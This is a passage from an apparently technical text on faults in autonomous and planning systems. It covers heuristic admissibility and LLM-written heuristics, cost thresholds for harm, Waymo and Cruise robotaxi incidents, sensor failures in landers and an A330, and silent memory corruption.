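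Testing admissibility directly would require the true cost from every state, which is what the heuristic is supposed to save the planner from computing. Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, instead prove two simpler properties. The heuristic must be zero at every goal, and it must be consistent, which means that

*h*(*s*) ≤ *c* + *h*(*s′*)

for every action that leads from *s* to *s′* at a cost of *c*. Along any plan, *h* can then fall by no more than the cost of each action, and it ends at zero. Its starting value therefore can't exceed the cost of the plan. In the example, moving from A to G costs 3 and *h*(G) is 0, so *h*(A) can be at most 3. A program could reject the value of 6 by looking at that one action.

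### Deliberate shortcuts

Many designers deliberately give up the guarantee of an optimal plan. Weighted A* multiplies *h* by a factor *w* greater than 1, which favours states that seem close to the goal. If the original heuristic is admissible, the plan's cost is at most *w* times the optimum. Greedy best-first search ignores *g* and has no such limit.

_LLM-Aided A* Search in Non-Geometric Network Graphs_ (2026) measured the trade-off between search effort and route cost on networks of 1,000 nodes. Ordinary A* expanded 76.4 nodes on average. Steering the search with waypoints suggested by a language model reduced the average to 64.9 but slightly increased the route cost. Greedy search expanded 43.5 nodes, but increased the route cost about eleven times as much as the waypoints did.

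Whether returning the route costing 6 is a fault depends on the system's purpose and whether anyone chose to accept a worse route. If the designers of a warehouse robot accepted routes up to 50% longer in exchange for quick answers, the robot is working as intended. If they promised the shortest route, or believed that their heuristic was admissible, returning this route is a fault.

A reasonable trade-off can also become a fault when someone reuses the software. A hospital might adopt the warehouse planner for delivering blood, for which a 50% longer journey may be unacceptable. The code is unchanged, so the only protection is a record of what the original designers gave up and why.

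### Pruning away the only solution

A finite overestimate only makes A* expand a state later. If the road from B to G were closed, A* with *h*(A) = 6 would still expand A and return the right route. But planners also save work by pruning, which means permanently discarding states. A* prunes every state with an infinite *h*, because an infinite value is supposed to mean that no plan leads from that state to the goal. If the road from B were closed and a faulty heuristic gave A an infinite value, A* would discard A, run out of states and report that no route exists.

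Correct pruning is very valuable. In Spanner, a standard test problem for planners, a worker walks along a one-way path to a gate, where loose nuts need tightening. The worker can pick up spanners along the way but can't go back for them, and each spanner works only once. The heuristic that Pereira and colleagues obtained from a language model prunes a state if the spanners in hand plus those still ahead are fewer than the loose nuts. Their planner solved 72 of 90 Spanner tasks, compared with 30 for Scorpion, a leading conventional planner.

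Suppose the programmer had forgotten to count the spanners in the worker's hands. In a task with one nut and one spanner, picking up the spanner leaves none ahead of the worker, so the planner would prune the resulting state. Because every solution passes through that state, the planner would report that the task is impossible. Its output would be the same as for a task that really is impossible.

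In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) instructed a language model to keep *h* finite for every solvable state. The heuristic they selected for Spanner adds a large number, instead of infinity, when a nut has no spanner. A planner therefore leaves such states until last but can still return to them.

Beam search keeps only the few best-ranked states at each step and discards the rest. If it kept just one, the faulty *h*(A) would make it keep B and discard A. It would then find no route if the road from B to G were closed.

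### Putting a price on harm

A cost function puts different drawbacks, such as delay and injury, on one scale so that the system can compare them. Suppose a car has to decide whether to stop for a possible hazard. Stopping costs *S*. Driving on causes harm with probability *p*, and the harm costs *H*, so the expected cost of driving on is *pH*. The car should stop when *pH* is greater than *S*, which is when

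*p* > *S* / *H*

With a stopping cost of 100 and a harm cost of 100,000, the threshold is 0.001, so the car stops for any risk above 0.1%. If a developer sets the harm cost at 1,000, the threshold rises to 0.1. The car then drives on at a risk of 2%, because it calculates an expected cost of 20 instead of the correct 2,000. It would do the same at every such hazard, and after 50 the chance of having caused harm at least once would be about 64%.

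Developers can check costs by translating them into the risks that the system will accept. A reviewer might see nothing wrong with a cost of 1,000, but would clearly see that the policy "drive on at a 2% risk of hitting someone" is wrong.

Underestimating *p* has the same effect as underestimating *H*. If the threshold is correctly set at 0.1% but the software estimates a 2% risk as 0.05%, the car also drives on. Low thresholds require the software to distinguish reliably between very small probabilities. By the rule of three, developers need about 3,000 similar cases without harm to show that a risk is below 0.1%.

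The formula also assumes that stopping removes the danger, but a sudden stop on a fast road might cause a collision from behind. If a risk *q* remains after stopping, the car should stop only when (*p* − *q*)*H* is greater than *S*. Setting thresholds too low can therefore be dangerous as well as a nuisance, and developers sometimes add rules to suppress false alarms, as Uber did with the one-second braking delay in its Tempe test car.

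### Waymo and flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that Salado Creek swept the car away and that crews recovered it four days later. Another empty Waymo car had become stuck in high water in the city on 4 April.

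Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because, according to the recall report, they may slow but not stop after detecting a potentially impassable flooded lane on a higher-speed road. Slowing down is a good response to most hazards, because a slower car has more time to react and does less damage, but deep water can carry away a slow car too.

One possible explanation is that developers gave stopping a higher cost on fast roads, where it is more dangerous. Under the cost formula, raising the cost from 100 to 1,000 would raise the threshold from 0.1% to 1%, so the car would enter water that it would have stopped for on a quiet street. The software might also have underestimated the water's depth or had a rule to slow down for water on fast roads. Waymo left the cause field in the report blank and has not published the code, the thresholds or how the car estimated risk.

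On the day of the accident, Waymo began keeping its cars away from places and weather with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. This made the cars less likely to encounter a flooded fast road but did not change what they would do if they encountered one. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report.

In early May, a Waymo car in Austin seems to have made the opposite mistake. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* reports that the car blocked a lane, apparently because of water on the road, while human drivers in the next lane got through without trouble. Lowering the threshold for stopping makes the San Antonio mistake rarer but the Austin one more common. Reducing both requires a better estimate of the water's depth.

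Fleet size also affects how often bad choices occur. Waymo says it provides more than half a million trips a week (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*). At that rate, a bad choice made once in a million trips would occur about every two weeks.

### Rules that are right in general

A rule fixes the response in advance, so the system doesn't have to weigh the consequences each time, but the rule's author has to foresee the exceptions. Waymo's software had a sensible rule against obstructing priority vehicles, but it made cars drive past stopped school buses. The fix that Waymo described to NHTSA ranks waiting for the bus above getting out of its way.

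Reordering priorities doesn't always fix the problem. In June 2026 Waymo gave freeway construction zones a higher priority, but its cars entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, also describes a car that tried to overtake police who were holding back freeway traffic with a rolling roadblock. The car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. Overtaking slow vehicles is normally fine, but the police were driving slowly on purpose. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

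### The Cruise collision

A rule about what to do after a crash contributed to a much more serious accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. The accident involved an empty driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. A woman was crossing the road against a pedestrian signal when a human driver in the next lane hit her and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi hit her too, stopped, and started moving again with her underneath.

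Cruise commissioned a technical analysis from Exponent, an engineering consultancy, and published it (Cruise, 2024). The following timeline comes from that analysis and from *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), a safety engineer's study of the same material.

| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The front bumper hits the woman at 18.6 mph; the software records a side impact |
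| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation makes the software order a stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet |

After a collision, Cruise's software estimated what the car had hit and where, assessed the severity, and selected a response. It would have selected an emergency stop for a frontal impact with a person, but for this supposed side impact it selected an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves out of traffic before parking.

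The software got the location wrong because the woman was so close to the car that its lidar (laser) sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software had also stopped recognising her as a pedestrian, but Exponent found that this did not affect the response, because the collision software treated everything other than a vehicle or large object as a vulnerable person.

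Even an outermost lane stop should not have required any movement, since the car was already in the outermost lane. But the car's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software determined that the car had to go further. If either the software's identification of the impact location or the map had been correct, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

Pulling over after a minor collision makes sense because a car standing in a live lane may be hit from behind or hold up an ambulance. The city had already clashed with Cruise over cars that got in the way of emergency crews. The industry calls the parked state a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that this means a stable stopped condition intended to reduce the risk of a crash, which doesn't guarantee the lowest possible risk despite the name.

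If the benefit of clearing the lane is 100 and the harm of dragging a person is 100,000, the cost formula allows the car to move only if the chance that someone is underneath is below 0.1%. This car had just hit something that it was treating as a person and was no longer tracking it, so no sensible estimate could have been that low. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed permission from a remote assistant before moving. Instead, it moved about a twentieth of a second after stopping, and the assistants connected when it was already pulling over.

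Exponent named the mistaken side-impact classification as the root cause of the second movement and found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the accident. In this narrow sense of "fault", software that runs as designed has none. But a rule that allows the car to drive off because of one unreliable classification is faulty when judged by the car's intended function.

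The two analyses also differ on whether the car could have avoided the first impact. Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid the woman even if it had reacted to the other driver's collision. Koopman, using Exponent's calculations, argues that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have prevented any contact.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023. It stated that the updated software would have kept the car stationary in this accident, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the agency's investigation after Cruise shut down. Outsiders cannot check how the update works. The published version of Exponent's analysis blacks out many of the inputs to the collision software, the severity and response tables, and the criteria for where a car may pull over. It is therefore unclear whether the software accounted for the possibility that it had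 the location wrong.

### Comparing choices with the best solution

The most direct test of a heuristic is to solve small problems exactly and compare its estimates with the true costs. In the example, working backwards from the goal gives a true cost of 3 from A and 4 from B, which shows that the estimate of 6 is too high. Comparing estimates is a stricter test than comparing final routes, because a heuristic can overestimate in many places and still lead to the best route.

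This test can miss faults because exact solutions are available only for small problems, and a heuristic may go wrong only on large ones. Engineers also cannot compute a best solution for most decisions on a public road, partly because people disagree about the costs.

### Tests that compare two related cases

Metamorphic testing does not require a known right answer. The tester changes a problem in a way that should have a predictable effect on the result, runs both versions and checks whether the two results are related as expected.

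Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing*, applied metamorphic testing to simulated household robots. In one case, a robot took 367 steps to find a toilet. When the researchers added an intermediate destination, it needed only 113 steps in total. Adding a stop can't shorten the best route, because any route that includes the stop also reaches the toilet. The first route was therefore wasteful, and the researchers could prove this without knowing the best one.

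The researchers used four kinds of change: sending the robot on a detour, replacing one of its actions with an irrelevant one, making the goal stricter, and altering the look of the room through details such as materials and lighting. None of these should let the robot finish sooner. Across four planning models, an average of 31.9% of the tests revealed a wasteful decision. The method selects tests that are likely to reveal different kinds of problem, so this figure isn't the share of all decisions that were wasteful. The method can also miss waste, because a robot passes if it takes an equally roundabout route in the original and changed versions.

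A related test looks for policies that solve a hard case but fail an easier one. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) traces the idea to planning research, where relaxing a problem is a standard way to derive heuristics. *Gimitest* (2026) applied the test to a policy trained to balance a pole on a moving cart. The testers made cases easier by starting the pole closer to vertical and found more than 100 easier cases that the policy failed despite solving the harder version.

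The result depends on whether the second case really is easier. A pole that leans left while swinging right is already moving back toward upright, so one that starts upright with the same swing might be harder to balance.

Developers could write similar tests for thresholds and rules. For example, a car's response should never be weaker in deeper water, or in the same water on a faster road. If Waymo's cars did stop for floods on slower roads, as the wording of the recall implies, the second test would have exposed the problem without requiring anyone to set a depth limit. A useful test for Cruise would have hidden the struck person from the sensors and checked that the car did not become more likely to move.

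### Heuristics written by language models

Experts used to write heuristics for particular problems by hand. In 2025, Corrêa and colleagues showed that language models could write them with little human effort. For each type of problem, the researchers asked a model for 25 heuristics written as Python programs, ran them all on training tasks and kept the best.

Between 8.5% and 64.5% of the programs, depending on the language model, crashed on every training task. But with the selected heuristics from the best model, DeepSeek R1, the planner solved 373 of 720 test tasks. The same planner solved 243 with a widely used conventional heuristic, and a much faster planner solved 324 with the best conventional one.

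The researchers had told the models that the heuristics did not need to be admissible, because any valid plan was acceptable. Some heuristics were inadmissible, such as the one for stacking blocks, which can overestimate the number of moves. The search algorithm still checked every action against the domain model, so a bad heuristic could slow the planner or lengthen its plans, but could not make a plan invalid. On some lift-scheduling tasks, the plans had about 1,500 steps.

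The loss of the guarantee is easier to overlook when a system uses a well-known algorithm. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026) surveyed programs that search through a language model's possible reasoning steps, including two that use A*. None of the programs calculates its heuristic from an explicit model of the problem. The two that use A* rely on learned or guessed estimates that may be too high, so they lack the guarantee of finding the best answer that A* is known for.

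In October 2026, Pereira and colleagues restored the guarantee by having a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write each heuristic with a proof that it is admissible. Lean, a proof-checking program, verified the proofs. The model succeeded on all 13 types of problem, averaging about 70 minutes and $17 per type. With these heuristics, the planner solved 348 of 1,170 test tasks, compared with 272 for Scorpion.

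One of the simpler heuristics is for a lift that carries passengers between floors. It is

*h* = 2*W* + *R* + *F*

where *W* is the number of passengers waiting, *R* is the number riding, and *F* is the number of different floors the lift still has to visit. A waiting passenger has to get in and out, which takes two actions, and a riding passenger only has to get out. Suppose the lift is on floor 1, and two people on floor 2 want to go to floor 5. Then *h* = 4 + 0 + 2 = 6, which is exactly right: the lift moves, both people get in, it moves again, and both get out. A program that counted floors separately for each passenger would give 4 + 0 + 4 = 8 and would no longer be admissible. That mistake would be invisible in any test where no two passengers shared a floor, but the proof would fail.

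Each proof depends on assumptions about the task, which the planner checks before it starts. One check exposed a mistake in a training task from a 2023 planning competition. The task's initial state listed a tile as clear when a robot was standing on it, so a planner could have sent a second robot onto the same tile. The checks can also be too strict. They rejected three test tasks, one of which Scorpion solved.

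The proofs apply only to the domain model, and Pereira and colleagues warn that an inaccurate model can still lead to unsafe or wasteful plans.

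## Sensor failures and a false picture of the world

A planner with an accurate domain model and a good choice criterion also needs the rover's position, which comes from sensors. Usually, a program called an estimator combines each sensor reading with a prediction of what the reading should be, and its output becomes part of the operational state. The planner receives a statement such as "the rover is at the rock", usually without the readings behind it, so it has little chance of detecting a false one.

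### Ways a reading can be wrong

| Failure mode | What the system receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck value | The same reading, whatever happens | A battery gauge that shows 12 units while the charge falls |
| Bias | The true value plus a constant error | A rangefinder that always reads 4 metres too far |
| Drift | An error that grows over time | A gyroscope that becomes less accurate as it warms up |
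| Spike | A brief, large error | A single sonar echo from the wrong object |
| Dropout | Nothing, or a blank | A camera with a loose cable |
| Delay | A correct reading from an earlier moment | A position that arrives two seconds late |
| Saturation | The sensor's maximum, when the true value is higher | A gyroscope on a lander that spins too fast for it |

*Detection of Faulty Sensors Based on a Dynamic Bayesian Network* (2026) compares several of these faults in a simulated robot that steers through a doorway using 13 sonar sensors. With one stuck sensor, the robot hit a wall or lost its path in 14.6% of trials, compared with 11.1% for a bias, 3.8% for drift and 1.0% for spikes. With five stuck sensors, the rate was 67.4%. The ranking presumably depends on the size of the simulated errors, but it makes sense that a spike does less harm, since the next reading is correct.

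Ordinary random noise can also change decisions. In *Analyzing and Improving Resilience and Robustness of Autonomous Systems*, Wan, Swaminathan and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 2 metres to the depth camera of a simulated drone. The noise made obstacles look larger, so the drone kept planning new routes round them. Its average flight time rose from 124 to 262 seconds, and its success rate fell from 100% to 82%.

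### Broken sensors and sensors outside their limits

A rangefinder can give a useless reading because its laser has lost power or because it is working normally in thick fog. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) relates this difference to two car safety standards. Hardware, calibration and software faults fall under ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions. Fog, glare and other outside conditions fall under ISO 21448, which deals with harm that occurs without a malfunction.

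One way to tell a broken sensor from one operating outside its limits is to ask whether a new sensor of the same model would give the right reading. If it would, the old sensor is broken. If not, the designers need a different kind of sensor or software that recognises when the readings are unreliable.

Sometimes an outside condition causes a hardware fault, as when heat shifts a sensor's calibration. Possenti and colleagues put such combined faults in a separate category and found that earlier research had barely catalogued them.

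### How a bias enters the estimate

Most estimators use some version of this update:

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (reading − prediction)

The gain *K* is between 0 and 1, and is higher when the designers trust the sensor more than the prediction. The Kalman filter, the best-known estimator, calculates *K* from the expected uncertainty of each.

Suppose the rover is standing 100 metres from its base, and its estimate is correct. Its rangefinder has a bias and reads 104 metres. With *K* = 0.25, the new estimate is 100 + 0.25 × 4 = 101 metres. Because the rover is not moving, 101 becomes the next prediction, and the next biased reading pulls the estimate up to 101.75. After *n* updates, a bias of *b* has produced an error of

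*b* × (1 − (1 − *K*)ⁿ)

which is 3.8 metres after ten updates and approaches the full 4 metres. A lower gain only delays this. Averaging many readings reduces random noise, because the errors partly cancel, but a bias has the same sign every time.

As the estimate approaches 104 metres, the difference between reading and prediction shrinks to zero. The estimator's figures then look perfect, although the estimated position is wrong by 4 metres. If the planner sends the rover to a rock 150 metres from base, the rover will stop at 146 metres and photograph bare ground.

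With a second rangefinder that reads correctly, an estimator that weights both equally uses their average, 102 metres, and the error settles at 2 metres, half the bias. The two readings also keep differing by 4 metres, which shows that something is wrong but not which sensor is faulty.

### Rejecting implausible readings

Many estimators keep out spikes with a gate, which discards any reading too far from the prediction. With a gate of 10 metres, the rover would discard a sudden reading of 300 metres.

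Slow drift can pass through the gate because the estimate moves along with it. If the rangefinder's error grows by 1 metre per update and *K* is 0.25, the difference between reading and prediction levels off at 1 / 0.25 = 4 metres, so the gate keeps accepting the readings however large the total error becomes.

The gate can also reject correct readings. Suppose the rover predicts its position by counting wheel turns, and its wheels slip in sand. The prediction is 120 metres, but the rover is still at 100, and a working rangefinder reports 100. The difference is 20 metres, so the estimator discards the reading and keeps 120. The next prediction starts from 120, so the estimator discards the next correct reading too. A single prediction error can therefore make the estimator keep rejecting the one sensor that could correct it.

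Some estimators widen the gate after each rejection, because the prediction becomes less certain without new readings. They eventually accept the healthy rangefinder's readings again, but they would also accept readings from a broken one. The size of the difference between a reading and the prediction is not enough to determine which is wrong.

### Hakuto-R Mission 1

A gate of this kind contributed to the loss of a Moon lander on 26 April 2023. The Japanese company ispace (2023) published its analysis of the flight data a month later. The lander had descended as planned from an altitude of about 100 km. According to SpaceNews, the altitude calculated from its motion sensors had converged with its laser rangefinder readings.

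The lander then flew over the rim of a crater, where the ground dropped by about 3 km. The measured altitude rose sharply, as it should have. But it now differed from the estimated altitude by more than the designers had allowed for, so the software classified the reading as a sensor fault and blocked the altitude data from then on.

Without those readings, the lander's altitude estimate reached zero while the lander was still about 5 km above the surface. It was upright and had slowed to less than 1 metre per second, as required for touchdown. It kept descending slowly until its fuel ran out, and then apparently fell to the surface.

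ispace had added the filter to keep the lander stable if the rangefinder failed. That was a reasonable precaution, but its threshold depended on an assumption about the terrain. The company had changed the landing site after the critical design review in February 2021, and its simulations did not adequately cover the terrain along the new route. The fault in the knowledge was therefore partly a design-time fault, which lay dormant until the lander crossed the rim.

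The company's second lander crashed on 6 June 2025, also after a problem with altitude data. This time, ispace (2025) found that the laser rangefinder had delivered valid measurements too late for the lander to slow down. The company ruled out the landing software as the cause and concluded that the rangefinder had probably deteriorated in flight or had never performed as well as expected. *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace's Mission 2* (2025) reports that the software changes made after the first crash had worked. Those changes improved how the software judged readings, but they could not supply the missing ones.

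### Schiaparelli

Schiaparelli, a European Space Agency (ESA) test lander, crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the published version of the official inquiry, traces the crash to a measurement that was briefly out of range.

The lander tracked its orientation by adding up the rotation rates from an inertial measurement unit. When its parachute opened, the lander swung so fast that one of the rates exceeded the unit's range, and the unit correctly raised a saturation flag. While the flag was up, the navigation software treated the lander as turning steadily at the maximum measurable rate, although it was swinging back and forth.

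The error depended on how long the flag stayed set. At 150 degrees per second, for example, 15 milliseconds would add about 2 degrees, while 1.1 seconds would add 165. The project team believed that the flag lasted 15 milliseconds, but it lasted much longer, and the estimated orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees. The lander was soon hanging almost straight below its parachute, but the orientation stored in its operational state was nearly upside down.

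This did no visible harm until the radar came on about a minute later. The radar measured the distance to the ground along the lander's axis, and the software converted it into altitude:

altitude = distance × cos(angle from vertical)

The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a correct distance of 3.7 km would become an altitude of about −3.6 km. The software did not check that altitude was positive.

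The lander's software compared the radar data with the inertial data, and this check failed for more than five seconds. But the designers had considered only radar faults as a cause of such a disagreement. They had also reasoned that the lander could not land without radar, so after the time limit the software used the radar data anyway, still combined with the false orientation.

The negative altitude was below the limit for releasing the parachute, so the lander released it. The thrusters fired for only three seconds because the rule for switching them off used the lander's energy, the sum of an altitude term and a speed term. At an estimated altitude of −3.6 km on Mars, the lander would have needed a speed of about 160 metres per second just to bring the total up to zero. The software therefore shut the thrusters down at a real altitude of 3.7 km, and the lander hit the ground 34 seconds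 later at about 150 metres per second.

The investigators found no sign that the inertial unit had malfunctioned. Its readings agreed with rotation rates that they calculated separately from accelerometer data. Simulations at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory produced many cases of saturation, so the investigators concluded that the team should have expected it. The team's parachute model had left out the pulsing of the canopy, and that pulsing alone was enough to explain the high rates. Nobody had tested how the unit behaved in saturation after it was delivered.

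Tolker-Nielsen reports that the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds. In that case, probably nobody would have discovered the other weaknesses, including the missing altitude check.

### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched nose down at 37,000 feet. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), explains how false data from one of three units got past the aircraft's filter.

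The data concerned the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle is too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, so the flight control computers push the nose down. Each of the three units supplied its own value, and the computers normally used the average of units 1 and 2.

Two checks protected this average. If a unit differed too much from the median of the three for more than one second, the computers rejected its air data for the rest of the flight. As soon as unit 1 or 2 differed too much, the computers stopped using current values and held the last good value for 1.2 seconds. They then took the current average once without comparing the units or limiting how fast the value could change.

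A single spike was harmless, because it ended before the computers looked again. But unit 1 was producing repeated spikes, and two of them came 1.2 seconds apart. Airbus reproduced the aircraft's recorded movements in a simulation with these values:

| Time after the first spike began | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Value the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | About 2.3° | About 2.3° | 2.3° |
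| 0 seconds | Spike | 2.3° | 2.3°, held |
| 1.2 seconds | 50.6°, second spike | 2.3° | 26°, the average |

Unit 1 was wrong by about 48 degrees, and half of that error passed into the average, as in the rangefinder example. With the average at 26 degrees, two protective functions responded together and moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 10 degrees. The captain pulled back on the sidestick immediately, but this had no effect for almost two seconds.

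The median of the three values would have stayed at about 2.3 degrees. Airbus had good reason not to use it, because sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the fuselage. When the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both could be wrong in the same way and outvote sensor 1. The design Airbus chose to prevent this left a gap in the protection against a single faulty unit.

The ATSB considered it likely that the unit was sending the value of one quantity with the label of another, but could not establish what triggered the fault. Investigators knew of only three occurrences of the fault in more than 128 million hours of operation. The two-spike problem had caused a dive only once in more than 28 million flight hours. By most standards the filter was very effective, and ordinary testing probably would not have found the gap unless someone had thought of repeated spikes. Airbus redesigned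 the algorithm after the dive.

### Sensor faults in learned policies

A neural network that turns camera images directly into movements may have no separate estimator or gate to examine, so researchers feed it faulty data and observe what the robot does.

Suh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blackout vs. Freeze*, tested two such models, π₀.₅ and NVIDIA's GR00T, on the simulated LIBERO tasks. They made one of the robot's two cameras either go black or keep repeating an old image. When the camera showing the whole scene went black, π₀.₅ succeeded in 28.9% of attempts and GR00T in 51.6%. When it froze, both succeeded in less than 10%. Faults in the wrist camera lowered success rates even more.

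The frozen image also made failures more violent. In one set of attempts with a faulty wrist camera, π₀.₅ disturbed other objects 5.3% of the time with a black image and 42.7% with a frozen one. The rate of sustained high contact forces rose from 0% to 36.0%. With a frozen image, the robot's movements were almost normal for the first 20 steps, but after 50 they bore almost no relation to the correct ones. This is probably because a frozen image looks valid but never shows the arm reaching its target, so the model gets no cue to stop.

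A black image was worse than a frozen one in one respect. The robot dropped objects more often if the wrist camera failed after the gripper had closed, especially when the model had no data on the robot's own position (proprioception).

A real robot arm controlled by π₀.₅ completed the task in nine of ten trials when the scene camera's image was black and in five of ten when it was frozen, but never when the wrist camera was faulty. Ten trials are too few to estimate success rates precisely, though the pattern matches the simulations. Training the models on black images helped in some conditions but increased unintended contact in others.

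The harm also depends on where the false data goes. In tests by Cui and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 97.0% of the time when the arm position reported to the network was completely wrong, apparently because the network located the arm by camera. But when the researchers put a 2 cm error into the position used by the motor controller, success fell from 96.0% to 47.0%. Engineers can't assume that a result for one model applies to another. *PredVLA* (2026) reports that a much smaller network relied more on proprioceptive data than on visual data. Replacing half of its visual data with data from an unrelated attempt lowered success by less than five percentage points on the shorter tasks, while replacing a quarter of its proprioceptive data lowered success by almost 50 points on one group of them.

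Tests on recorded data are also a poor guide to what happens on the road. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) applied 72 kinds of camera and laser-scanner disturbance to recordings, then took those that ran fast enough and tested them on a full-size car at 20 km/h. One image filter caused very little steering error on the recordings, but when it was applied at full strength on the car, the car collided after 96% of the route. Simulated raindrops caused eight times as much error on the recordings, yet the car finished the route.

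The laser-based system, which had a conventional planner, gave similarly mixed results. With one type of noise, it still detected about 96% of the objects it normally would, but the car failed at every strength tested. With randomly thinned data, it detected only 74% of them, yet the car completed the route. Lambertenghi and colleagues saw parked vehicles vanish and reappear between frames. This may explain some of the failures, because a planner can react badly to an obstacle that keeps disappearing. The study had only 119 runs on the road for dozens of disturbances, so chance could account for any individual result.

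### Redundancy and common causes

The usual protection against a faulty sensor is to install more than one. Suppose each of three sensors gives a false reading once in 1,000 times. If the faults are independent, two or more sensors are wrong at the same moment only about three times in a million. Faulty sensors are also unlikely to be wrong by the same amount, so a vote among the three will usually expose them.

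If a shared cause, such as ice or a power fault, misleads all three sensors once in 10,000 times, such failures are rarer than individual faults but about 33 times as frequent as a coincidence of independent faults. Sensors misled by the same cause also tend to agree, so the vote makes the false value look more trustworthy. Adding a fourth and fifth sensor of the same kind makes a coincidence of independent faults even rarer but has no effect on the shared cause.

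The value of a spare therefore depends on the fault. On Schiaparelli, a second inertial unit of the same model would almost certainly have saturated too. On Hakuto-R Mission 1, a second rangefinder would have shown the same rise in altitude at the crater rim. The matching readings would have been good evidence against a sensor fault, but only if the software had compared them before rejecting both. On ispace's second lander, an identical spare would have helped if only the first rangefinder had deteriorated, but probably not if all units of that model performed worse than expected.

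Using different kinds of sensors removes some shared causes of failure. Fog scatters light, which affects both cameras and laser scanners, but radar is much less sensitive to it. Radar has its own weaknesses, such as reflections that look like nonexistent objects. Possenti and colleagues point out that combining sensors can also hide a fault without identifying the faulty sensor. A car may then keep driving normally after it has lost its backup.

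Copies of the software can share a fault too. Each of the A330's main flight control computers had two channels that checked each other. Separate teams wrote the channels' programs, but both worked from the same specification, which contained the gap in the filter. During the dive, the channels disagreed because they sampled the data at slightly different times, and control of the elevators passed to a second computer. That computer used the same algorithm and commanded another dive less than three minutes later.

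The A330's record before and since suggests that redundancy is still worth having, but designers need to examine what the redundant units have in common and how the system resolves conflicts between them. Schiaparelli's software detected a conflict between two different sources of information but kept the wrong one, even though the radar was receiving echoes from the ground, which would have been impossible if the lander had really been upside down.

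## Undetected memory corruption

A memory fault can change a correct sensor reading before the planner uses it. Suppose the rover stores its position as 40 metres from base, and a moment later the same memory cells hold 44. The new number is a plausible position, so the planner will use it. If no check reports the change, engineers call it silent corruption.

### How stored data changes

Cosmic rays are fast particles from outside the solar system. When they hit the upper atmosphere, they produce showers of neutrons, and a neutron that strikes an atom in a chip can release enough charge to turn a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse. This is called a single-event upset. The memory cell suffers no lasting damage and will correctly hold the next value written to it.

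Upsets are more common at high altitude, where there is less air overhead to block radiation. During a solar storm on 11 November 2025, they may have peaked at around 60 per hour per gigabyte of aircraft memory, according to *Single Event Upset*, published by SIDC, a Belgian centre that monitors the Sun. Radiation at cruising altitude was then nearly ten times its normal level, which suggests a normal rate of about six upsets per hour. At that rate, some bit in the gigabyte would flip every ten minutes, although any particular one of its 8 billion bits would flip only about once in 150,000 years. In the most extreme storms, upsets could rise from a few per hour to thousands, according to the University of Surrey's *Extreme space weather could disrupt flights and expose passengers to high radiation* (2026).

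Spacecraft have even less protection. *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* (*Astronomy*, 2025) quotes a study that attributes a software error on NASA's Perseverance Mars rover to an upset, based on evidence the study describes as anecdotal. The rover lost data and stopped work for several days. Radiation-hardened chips are bigger, heavier and slower than ordinary ones and use more power, so airliners and even some satellites do without them (Daniels, 2026, *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*). Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Where Linux Breaks Under Radiation*, used protons to cause failures in commercial chips running Linux.

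A defective processor can also compute the wrong value in the first place. Some defects pass factory tests and appear only as the chip ages, heats up or runs under heavy load. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), a paper by engineers at Facebook (now Meta), describes a processor core that calculated the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156. A program used the result as the size of a file, treated the file as empty and left it out of a database. The same core calculated 1.1⁵² correctly, which made the defect very hard to find.

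Software can corrupt data even when the hardware works correctly. If the rover's program has room for five waypoints and writes a sixth, the sixth may overwrite the battery charge stored in the neighbouring memory cells. Or one task may read the rover's coordinates while another is halfway through updating them, and get the new *x* with the old *y*.

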